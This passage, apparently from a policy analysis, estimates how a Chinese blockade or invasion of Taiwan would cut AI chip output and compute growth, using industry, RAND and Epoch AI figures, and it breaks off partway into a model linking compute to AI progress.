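The view that war makes AI more dangerous is compatible with all the others. Sosis expects a war to slow AI, but also to leave little room for safety if leaders recognize AI's importance during it. People who agree with this could still disagree about whether the extra years outweigh the harm. Governments could also shorten the delay by merging companies, which would concentrate the remaining chips, or lengthen it by bombing data centres, which would destroy chips.

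The disagreements come down to five questions of fact:

1. How much of the world's AI chip output would stop, for how long, and how much compute would remain? A short stoppage with plenty of working chips would favour those who expect little delay.
2. How strongly does AI progress depend on growing compute? If automated researchers can replace experiments with thought, even a long shortage might cost little time.
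3. Would a delay produce safer AI? That depends on whether safety researchers would still get chips during the shortage, and on whether progress would jump when supply returned.
4. Would the United States or China be ahead after the war, and by how much? A company with a narrow lead has less time to spend on safety.
5. What would governments do with AI during the war? The case for a harmful war is much weaker if they leave it to companies, or if the fighting frightens them into an agreement.

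## How much AI chip production would stop, and for how long

Published figures for Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips range from about 60% to more than 90%, partly because sources define "advanced" differently. Chipmakers label manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes that fit more transistors into the same space. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a bank's policy note, gives Taiwan over 60% of production below 10 nm and over 90% below 3 nm. Insurance Journal (2026) reports 62% for the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses 92% for logic chips of 10 nm or smaller and 41% for everything below 22 nm.

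The bank and the RAND team give different figures even for the same class of chip, those under 10 nm, probably because their data differ in age. RAND's 92% comes from a 2021 industry report. A year later, no American factory was making chips of 7 nm or below, as McCallion noted in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022), but Intel and TSMC now both make them in Arizona.

Taiwan's share of AI chip production is near the top of the range on any count. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC's 3 to 5 nm lines for their AI processors, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, but that includes its output in Arizona. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts the share of AI-grade logic chips made in Taiwan at about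 90%. Taiwan's share at the end of 2026 is probably a little lower, because Arizona has begun producing Nvidia processors in volume.

Packaging is even more concentrated. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC did all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan in mid-2026. 赵's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* lists TSMC packaging plants in six places in Taiwan and reports that the company plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026) describes the development of one of the world's largest packaging bases in Chiayi county. So while TSMC builds in America, it is also adding to the capacity that a blockade would cut off.

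Taiwan has a smaller part in memory: Micron makes its share of the world's HBM there and in Japan.

### What Arizona can do so far

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. In 2026 it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It is also making processor dies for Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia AI chip than the H100.

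A Blackwell data-centre chip needs two large dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted on one base, and in mid-2026 no American plant was doing that assembly for Nvidia. Wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab were flown about 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where TSMC cut them into dies, then stacked and mounted the dies before the chips went to server assembly. In a blockade, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers but would have nowhere to send them for this work.

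Several companies are building the missing steps in the United States:

| Plant | What it will do | Promised start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm wafers | Running since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm wafers | Second half of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Packaging of HBM | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging plant | CoWoS and related packaging | Before 2029 |
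| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm-class wafers | By the end of the decade |

TSMC has changed its Arizona schedule several times. TSMC (2022) promised 3 nm production there in 2026, but the company later moved the date to 2028 and then forward to 2027. In December 2025 it planned to install the machines between July and September 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). By July 2026 it planned to install them in the last quarter of the year, as Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Once the machines arrive, engineers can need up to a year to get a line producing usable chips, and longer for the newest processes, which take more than 1,000 steps, so the 2027 target has little slack.

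The packaging plants matter more for AI than the wafer plants and are further behind. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to complete its first Arizona building in mid-2027. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging services from Amkor. TSMC's own Arizona packaging plant was in early construction in 2026. If every company keeps to its schedule, the first AI chips made from American wafers, with both the chips and their memory packaged in the United States, will appear around 2028 or 2029. If a war started before then, the United States would have good wafers but almost no way to package them into Nvidia's chips.

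TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona "after completion", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. He gave no completion date. TSMC has since raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, so the share could be higher. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but Taiwan responded in February 2026 that moving 40% of chip capacity was "impossible". Even if Wei's plan succeeds in full, a cut-off would stop about 70% of TSMC's most advanced production.

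### Samsung, Intel and the newcomers

Every AI chip designer would face Nvidia's difficulties in moving to Samsung (bidding, redesign, new photomasks and early faults) at the same time. How much capacity Samsung would have for these companies is a separate question.

Within the United States, Intel could do the most to replace lost production. Its Fab 52 in Arizona makes chips on a process called 18A, and an Intel executive said in December 2025 that it could start more than 10,000 wafers a week. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post whose figures are uncertain, estimates the fab's maximum at about 40,000 wafers a month, which is consistent with the executive's figure. The post puts TSMC's 2 nm lines in Taiwan at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and other estimates are as high as 140,000. Those lines are only the newest part of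 TSMC's capacity there. Intel also needs Fab 52 for its own processors, and it doesn't expect the proportion of working chips to reach the industry's normal level until early 2027.

Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico might be more useful in an emergency than the company's fab. It is the only American site doing advanced packaging at scale, though it has so far packaged mostly Intel's own products. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its AI chips in 2028. In principle, the plant could package dies from TSMC's Arizona fab that could not be packaged in Taiwan. But Nvidia designed Blackwell for TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and in mid-2026 it did not list Intel among its manufacturing partners. Switching to Intel would mean redesigning and retesting the package while other companies competed for the same line.

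Samsung is the only other company with long experience making advanced logic chips for outside customers. Most of its production is in South Korea and would keep running in a war confined to Taiwan. According to TrendForce, Samsung has also been fitting out a plant in Taylor, Texas, and plans to install 2 nm equipment there in 2026. McCallion cautioned in 2022 that Samsung could match TSMC's technology but struggled to make enough good chips to meet demand.

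Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, has aimed to start 2 nm production in 2027. It has never manufactured chips in volume, so it would be unwise to count on it for AI chips this decade. SpaceX plans to spend an initial $55 billion on a chip plant in Texas, according to Supply Chain Dive (2026), but the chips are mainly for its rockets and Tesla's cars and robots. The plant could not help in a crisis in the next few years.

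*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the amateur model, gives the only rough total. It assumes, without counting factories, that American and Chinese factories together would make about 10% or less of the former world supply, and it derives its 12- to 18-fold cut for American companies from that figure. The 10% seems about right for wafers in 2026. It is too high for finished chips in the first year, because of packaging, and probably too low for 2029 or later.

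AI chip sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a 90% loss would return the flow of new chips to its level two and a half years earlier. If the cut-off came at the end of 2026, AI developers would receive new compute at roughly the mid-2024 rate. A 70% loss would set the flow back about 16 months.

### What stops a fab that nobody bombs

Electricity is the obvious weak point. Fabs have internal grids and some protection against power cuts, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association said in ChinaTalk's 2022 podcast transcript *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* Such backup power is meant to cover grid faults and would not keep a fab running through a months-long fuel shortage. Natural gas is the hardest fuel to stockpile because Taiwan imports it as a liquid that must stay at about −160°C, so gas-fired power stations would probably run short before coal-fired ones.

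In July 2026, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had unsettled fuel supplies, Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Neither is neutral, since Gelsinger used to run TSMC's main American rival and the ministry has customers to reassure. In a long blockade the government would have to ration power, and it would surely give the fabs high priority. It is much less certain that they would come ahead of hospitals, water pumps and air defence for months.

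A power failure can stop chip production for longer than the outage itself. A wafer spends weeks in the fab, and a sudden stop can ruin the wafers in progress. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships. A fab that lost its wafers would therefore ship nothing new for at least four months after power returned, and engineers would first have to clean, test and recalibrate the machines.

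Besides power, a fab needs gases, chemicals, spare parts and people to fit those parts. Some of the gases and chemicals are hazardous or degrade with age, so a fab can't buy two years' worth in advance. Yadav and Reason, who wrote a report on Taiwan's fabs for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think lithography machines might not run for even a day without someone managing them. ASML and other toolmakers keep teams beside TSMC's engineers. If foreign governments told their citizens to leave Taiwan, many of these people would go in the first days of a crisis, perhaps before any ship had been turned back.

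Even without a blockade, insurers could disrupt some shipping and flights to Taiwan. Shipowners and airlines need cover against war damage, and insurers can withdraw it or raise the price after a single incident. Fuel tankers would be the most exposed, because they are slow, expensive and few. The cargo planes that carry finished AI chips out also bring in memory from Korea and dies from Arizona. A quarantine that left the airport open might barely reduce chip output for some weeks, while one that closed it would stop exports at once.

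A quarantine could also be selective. In the scenario for RAND's exercise, Chinese forces inspect all ships and aircraft, let most goods through, and forbid Taiwan to export high-end chips to the United States. TSMC would keep producing, but American AI companies would lose their supply unless they could buy through other countries.

China could also interrupt production without ships. Breckenfeld pointed to cyberattacks and disruption of the power grid, and the RAND team pointed to attacks on the undersea cables that carry chip designs and factory data.

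### If China occupied the fabs

If China captured TSMC's fabs, they would lose the suppliers they depend on. McCallion argues that China could not keep the fabs running for long, because the United States and its allies control equipment and materials that China cannot replace, above all ASML's EUV machines. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) therefore raises the possibility that Dutch lithography machines, rather than aircraft carriers, might deter the next war over Taiwan.

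TSMC's staff are as hard to replace as its machines. Breckenfeld thought Taiwan's value lies in its engineers and that training another such workforce would take a generation, so an invader could destroy TSMC's capability but not take it over. Hassan Khan, the other guest on the podcast, expected some engineers to be trapped and others to leave for fabs elsewhere, where their knowledge would help only after a delay.

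Yadav and Reason think governments would probably impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt they could keep them up, given the cost to everyone. The foreign embargo is the weakest part of McCallion's argument. Embargoing an occupied TSMC would also deprive the embargoing countries of chips for their own phones, cars and servers, and after a year of shortages some of them might prefer a Chinese-run TSMC to none. Output could then partly recover, with Beijing deciding who got the chips.

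### RAND's exercise

RAND used a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants respond to an invented crisis, to test how Americans might react. Martin and colleagues finished the research in August 2022. The players came from the executive branch, Congress and industries that depend on chips, and they worked as three teams in separate rooms. RAND staff ran the events and played China, Taiwan and the rest of the world. At each decision point, each team received a list of possible responses, which it could ignore, then chose a course of action and explained it to the other teams. RAND staff then judged whether the combined response would have worked.

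Both scenarios began in 2025 with the quarantine and the ban on chip exports to the United States. In one, Taiwan debated for a year and then agreed to unify with China, which took over TSMC without interrupting production. Skilled workers began to leave the island. The government players wanted to act at once to protect American chip designs and limit Chinese influence. The industry players saw little choice but to keep buying from TSMC, and feared a rash decision in Washington more than Chinese ownership of the company. None of the measures they recommended would have reduced American dependence in the near term.

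In the other scenario Taiwan resisted, and the supply of the best chips almost vanished. This time the government and industry teams agreed, and companies asked the government to allocate the few chips that American fabs could make. The rules excluded war, so the remaining choices were to stop supporting Taiwan and let production resume under Chinese control, or to support it and accept a depression.

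The degree of dependence surprised the players in both scenarios, and the government teams first asked for more analysis. Some suggested stockpiling or recycling chips, which the RAND team thought unrealistic. A phone processor works only in the product it was designed for. AI chips would be easier to stockpile, since a data centre can put an Nvidia processor to many uses, but they would become outdated quickly.

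Nobody played China as a thinking opponent in the exercise, and RAND's staff wrote the loss of chips into the script, so it can't show how likely that loss is. It also took place before AI companies became such large chip buyers. Its most useful result for AI is the request for rationing. A government that allocated scarce wafers could move Arizona's output from phones to AI processors, or to weapons, within months, and that choice might matter as much as the number of wafers.

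### Disabling the fabs on purpose

Some American writers have proposed that Taiwan or the United States should threaten to make the fabs useless if China invaded. In the best-known version, McKinney and Harris argued in 2021 that the threat might deter an invasion by removing one of the things China would gain. Their *Deterrence Gap* (2024) puts more weight on how the chip industry is protecting Taiwan less as American rules cut China off from advanced chips and TSMC builds abroad. They think an invasion within ten years is likely, a much higher estimate than most specialists give.

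Yadav and Reason doubt that a threat to destroy the fabs is credible. Taiwan would wreck the centre of its own economy, probably without deterring China's leadership, which wants the island for reasons older than the fabs. Destroying them could also damage morale, give China a propaganda victory and leave other countries with less reason to help. Yadav and Reason find it more believable that Taiwan would partially disable the fabs as a last resort, and they think evacuating key staff would be too difficult to organise in time.

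If McCallion is right, captured fabs would soon stop anyway for lack of foreign support, so destroying them would add little to the loss for AI developers elsewhere in the first years. It would matter later, because a peace settlement or a weakened embargo could bring intact fabs back into use in a year or two, while ruined ones would need rebuilding.

Fighting might damage Taiwan's chip plants without anyone intending it. TSMC has six major fabs in the Hsinchu Science Park. Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at the agency that runs the park suggested one missile there could halt iPhone production for several years and cost the world 6% to 10% of its economic output. That seems too much for a single missile, because TSMC makes its 2 nm chips in both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and has packaging plants all along Taiwan's west coast. Attacks on several sites could do that much damage.

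### From twenty months to fifteen years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the shortest estimate, 20 months, which it takes from another report without giving the reasoning behind it. The figure is plausible as the time a rival would need to match TSMC's technology, because Intel and Samsung already have processes of about the same generation.

The claim that chip output would stay at the level of the early 2000s for 15 years comes from the introduction to the ChinaTalk podcast, by its host and Pradyumna Prasad, and is not based on a model. A fall that deep is hard to believe, because Taiwan makes a little over a fifth of the world's semiconductors by MUFG's count and 41% of wafers by RAND's, and the factories elsewhere include Korean and American ones far more advanced than any that existed in 2005. It could happen only if losing Taiwanese materials and suppliers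 also crippled the fabs everywhere else. Breckenfeld gave a milder estimate on the podcast, saying that building the fabs would take a few years at best and that the industry would be "a decade behind, at least" if Taiwan's engineers were out of reach.

RAND's estimate falls between these, at two to five years for the United States and its allies to build and equip enough fabs to replace Taiwan's output. Martin and colleagues call their assumptions about tools, permits and workers optimistic. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators in 2023 that a halt at TSMC could cost the world economy up to $1 trillion a year "in the first few years", according to Silicon UK's *US Warns Of Economic Damage If China Invades Taiwan*. Her wording suggests that her analysts expected a disruption of similar length.

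TSMC's record in Arizona is a better guide to how long replacement fabs would take than any of the forecasts. The company took more than four years to go from choosing the site in 2020 to volume production in late 2024. Construction of the second fab had begun by December 2022, and volume production is due in the second half of 2027, nearly five years later. TSMC has been building in peacetime, with its own engineers from Taiwan and ASML's full support. Emergency powers would speed up permits and funding, and TSMC has been shortening its construction times. But every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines. By one estimate that Yadav and Reason cite, TSMC owns half of all ASML lithography machines in use, and ASML could not replace those quickly.

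Two to five years therefore looks too short to recover all of Taiwan's output, and five to eight seems more realistic if the Taiwanese engineers were unavailable. AI chips could recover sooner, because their buyers could outbid most others and governments would probably favour them. If Arizona's wafers were diverted from phones and the Amkor, SK Hynix and Intel packaging plants were running, AI chip output might return to its pre-war level in two to four years. That would still be far below the level it would have reached with a few more years of growth.

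The loss also depends on when the disruption starts. The table below assumes it begins in 2027, before the American packaging plants open. A disruption that began in 2030 might stop 70% to 80% of output instead of 90% or more, if the companies keep to their plans. These estimates are rough judgements from the evidence above. Each confidence rating covers both the loss and the duration unless the table rates them separately.

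| Kind of disruption | Share of AI chip output lost | Likely duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine at sea, with air freight still flying | 0–20% | As long as the quarantine lasts | Low; depends on fuel deliveries and insurers |
| Quarantine with a ban on chip exports to the United States | Little production, but most of the American supply | As long as the ban lasts | Low; depends on resale through other countries |
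| Blockade of a few weeks, with power kept on | Nearly all exports, most of them only delayed | The blockade plus a few weeks | Medium |
| Blockade of several months, with power cuts | 90% or more | The blockade plus four to twelve months | Medium |
| Negotiated takeover, with the fabs still running | Little at first; Beijing controls who buys | Indefinite | Low |
| Invasion, with the fabs intact but occupied | 90% or more | Two to four years, less if the embargo fails | High on the loss, low on the duration |
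| Invasion, with the fabs destroyed or disabled | 90% or more | Two to four years for AI chips, five to eight for all of Taiwan's output | High on the loss, low on the duration |
| Wider war that also stops Korean and Japanese suppliers | Close to 100% outside China | Five years or more | Low |

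## How much computing power would remain after a cut-off

If a cut-off stopped 90% of AI chip production, installed chips would keep running as long as they had electricity and spare parts, so the world would not lose 90% of its AI compute. The loss to AI developers would depend on the size of the installed stock relative to a year's output, and on how fast it wears out.

### The installed stock

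Almost all public figures on the stock of AI chips come from Epoch AI's databases. Epoch adds up the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold since 2022 and expresses the total in H100-equivalents. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. These are rated speeds, and real performance can differ.

By this count, the five companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's newest figure for yearly growth, published in November 2026, is 2.6-fold. If that rate held throughout 2026, the total would be about 52 million at the end of the year.

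A forecast measured in gigawatts gives a rough check on Epoch AI's total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. OpenAI then had 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 30 gigawatts would be about 27 million H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch AI's total. The gap is probably smaller, because many data centres run older chips that need more power for the same work.

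Some of the chips sold are not yet running, because installing them takes weeks or months. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, gives 20.2 million for 31 March 2026, which fits the shorter delay.

At the end of 2026, on the same assumptions, about 41 million would be running and 11 million would be on their way, so running compute could grow by about a quarter after the last shipment. But a blockade could trap some of those 11 million in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip designers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and Taiwanese firms do much of that assembly.

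### One year of growth without Taiwan

Suppose the stock grew by a factor g over the past year. If today's stock is 1, it was 1/g a year ago, so the past year's additions make up 1 − 1/g of what exists now, ignoring retirements. If a fraction r of that yearly output survives the cut-off, developers add r(1 − 1/g) over the next year, and the stock grows by a factor of

1 + r(1 − 1/g).

At the 2025 growth rate, the stock of computing power triples in a year (g = 3), so two thirds of it is less than a year old. If factories keep making a tenth of last year's output (r = 0.1), the stock grows over the next year by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 2/3, or 1.07. If they keep making three tenths, the factor is 1.2. If they match last year's output (r = 1), it is 1.67.

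With the newer figure, g = 2.6, the past year's additions are 62% of the stock and all the results are slightly lower. The last two columns show the total after a year of retirements, one if companies scrap every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, and the other if they scrap every chip sold before 2025.

| Share of last year's output that survives (r) | g = 3 | g = 2.6 | g = 2.6, chips of 2022–23 scrapped | g = 2.6, all chips from before 2025 scrapped |
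|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.49 |

The first row is closest to a long blockade or an invasion in 2027, which would probably stop 90% or more of output. The stock of computing power would stay roughly flat. On the old trend, it would have reached about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so developers would have about two fifths of the compute they expected by then, and about a sixth a year later.

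The value of g greatly affects how much growth developers lose but has little effect on how much remains. Since 1 − 1/g is less than 1, the stock can never grow by more than r. Capacity for running AI agents, which Epoch AI measures by accounting for memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. With g = 4.6 and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.08, close to the others, but it replaces a much steeper trend. Companies that sell AI agents would therefore lose more growth than the count of operations suggests.

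Growth in computing capacity may slow even without a war. Europe 2031 projects that yearly growth, measured in electrical power, will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can't build EUV machines fast enough. If so, a cut-off in 2030 would reduce developers' growth much less than one in 2027.

### When the chips wear out

Retirements look unimportant in the first year because so few of the chips are old. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales data, or 3% of the stock projected for the end of 2026. After that, the effect grows quickly because most of the stock would be about the same age and would reach the end of its life at about the same time.

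The next table shows the stock of computing power over time, in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming the cut-off comes at the end of 2026 and production then continues indefinitely at a tenth of its 2026 level.

| End of year | Chips never retire | Chips last six years | Chips last four years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2027 | 55 | 55 | 54 | 49 |
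| 2028 | 58 | 58 | 52 | 38 |
| 2029 | 62 | 60 | 42 | 10 |
| 2030 | 65 | 58 | 13 | 10 |

Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. Depending on the lifespan within that range, the stock of computing power could grow slightly by the end of 2029 or collapse. The best hard evidence is on how long chips are used for training. According to Epoch AI, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

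Those figures probably understate how long chips would last in a shortage. Companies normally stop training on a chip because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt. After a cut-off they could buy few newer chips, so they would keep the old ones until they broke, and could use parts from broken servers to repair others. The six-year column therefore looks more realistic than the three-year one. AI chip output might also recover within two to four years of an invasion, before the worst of the losses in the four-year column. If chips wore out sooner, or the fabs took longer to recover, AI developers would have to cut back on existing work.

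### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American companies with the largest data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and nearly 4 million of those came from chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

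Most of the companies that build frontier models rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
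| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million, less than 40% of what was running. The rest served image and video generators, biology, robotics, smaller developers of language models, companies running free downloadable models, and the systems that choose posts and ads on Google's and Meta's sites.

OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own lab, DeepMind. While new chips keep arriving, Google can supply Anthropic and expand DeepMind at the same time. After a cut-off, any chip it rented to Anthropic would be unavailable to DeepMind. Contracts would protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's access for a time, but a cloud provider with its own AI lab would have a strong reason not to renew them.

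### Getting more research out of a fixed stock

A developer with no new chips can still give its researchers more compute by taking it from customers. If a company uses 30% of its compute for research and training and raises that to 60%, research compute doubles. Customers' share falls from 70% to 40%, so the company can serve a little over half of its former traffic. It could not double research compute again, because that would take 120% of its chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it could double its research compute only by shutting down ChatGPT and everything else it sells.

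Customers also pay for the chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and could not keep that up for long if it lost half its customers. Higher prices might make up part of the lost revenue, since a company serving fewer people in a severe shortage could charge each of them a lot more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

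Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those agents run on inference chips, so a company short of compute would have to decide how to divide it between experiments and the AI systems that help write them.

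Leading developers could also outbid other users for existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved compute from one developer to another without requiring any new chips. If the five leading developers had taken over every AI chip running at the end of 2025, they would have had about 2.6 times as much compute. The possible gain is now smaller because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry and so already hold a larger share. Google and Meta also would not readily give up the advertising systems that pay for their labs. Doubling the five developers' compute this way looks like an upper limit.

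Both measures together might quadruple a leading developer's research compute. OpenAI quadrupled its total computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, so the gain equals about one year of growth at its recent pace. A well-funded company could shield its researchers from most of the effects of a cut-off for that year, leaving less computing power for its customers and smaller competitors, but after that it would have no more to reallocate.

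Some work would be barely affected. A million H100-equivalents can support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and older chips can serve customers while the newest ones are used for training. The largest runs would be harder to expand. According to Epoch AI, the record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Without new chips, a company could exceed the capacity of the largest site only by moving hardware from other sites or training one model across several.

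Governments could move compute much faster than the market. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so Washington could redirect most of the supply by giving orders to those five. Pooling the compute of the five leading developers would give a single project about 3.5 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, more than the 2.5-fold gain that the amateur model of an invasion assumes from a merger. A government at war could also divert chips from AI research to intelligence, weapons or essential services.

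### The economic shock

The calculations so far assume that the world around data centres carries on as usual. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. That would be a bigger loss than in the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. It estimates that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of global output.

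Its economists modelled three kinds of damage:

- **Chips.** Losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. In the war case China also stops exporting its own chips. The economists assume that a factory missing one essential chip can't ship the product, so output in industries that use chips falls in line with the chip supply. Outside China it falls 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other products that need chips, such as cars. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, then give the knock-on losses, such as weaker demand for steel when car plants slow.
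- **Trade.** Trade between the United States and China stops completely, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and ports in East Asia lose capacity. Where an industry suffers both a chip shortage and lost exports, only the larger loss counts.
- **Finance.** Expected swings in share prices jump by about as much as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In the war case, output falls 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. The 40% loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. In the blockade case, China loses 8.9% and the United States 3.2%, so China's percentage loss is 2.8 times as large. This is close to a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

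The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Bloomberg Economics counts a full year of fighting for simplicity, though its economists think a few months more plausible and say that stockpiles could soften the loss. If every industry that depends on chips stopped entirely, the loss in the war case would exceed 15% of world output. The estimated financial shock looks much too mild. A war between the two largest economies, with Taiwan's fabs offline, would surely frighten investors more than the invasion of Ukraine did, and Bloomberg Economics concedes that heavy bets on AI could make the crash worse than its model implies.

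Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of American output, and used up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Much of that spending would stop in a cut-off because there would be few chips to buy. Outside investors co-own some data centres through joint ventures, and lenders hold others as collateral.

In a crash, finished data centres would probably become more valuable because nobody could replace their chips, and their lenders would be fairly safe unless a recession destroyed demand for AI. Developers of unfinished data centres would have loans to repay and no chips to rent out. Many would default, and banks would become reluctant to finance other projects.

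AI companies that depend on new investment would also struggle. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent the year before. If investors stopped funding it and it could not pay Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for the chips it rents, they would still have those chips and could use them or rent them to others. A crash would therefore do little to reduce the compute available in the first year or two, though it could change who controls that compute and break up research teams.

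The financial damage would matter more once chips returned. Chipmakers would need money to rebuild fabs while cloud companies needed it to replace worn-out chips and finish abandoned buildings. Investors who had just lost heavily on empty data centres might not lend as much as before, in which case AI compute would grow slowly for some time even after TSMC or its replacements were producing again.

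## How much AI progress depends on growing computing power

If the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, how fast AI models improved would depend on how much of the earlier progress came from adding compute every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence.

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have also been timed on. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data that the company's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

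### From compute to longer tasks

The model starts with what a trained system can do:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the system, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice as much compute. F is whatever function converts "effective compute" (A × C) into a time horizon.

Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

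dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which developers spend on research trials rather than on the final model. λ sets how much research speeds up when E rises, and β sets how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β rises and lowers the growth rate, and in this model only more experimental compute can offset that. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate g_E, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β) × g_E, where the two effects balance.

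Time horizon then grows at

g_Y = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

where g_C is the growth rate of training compute and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at one rate, g, and the equation reduces to

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

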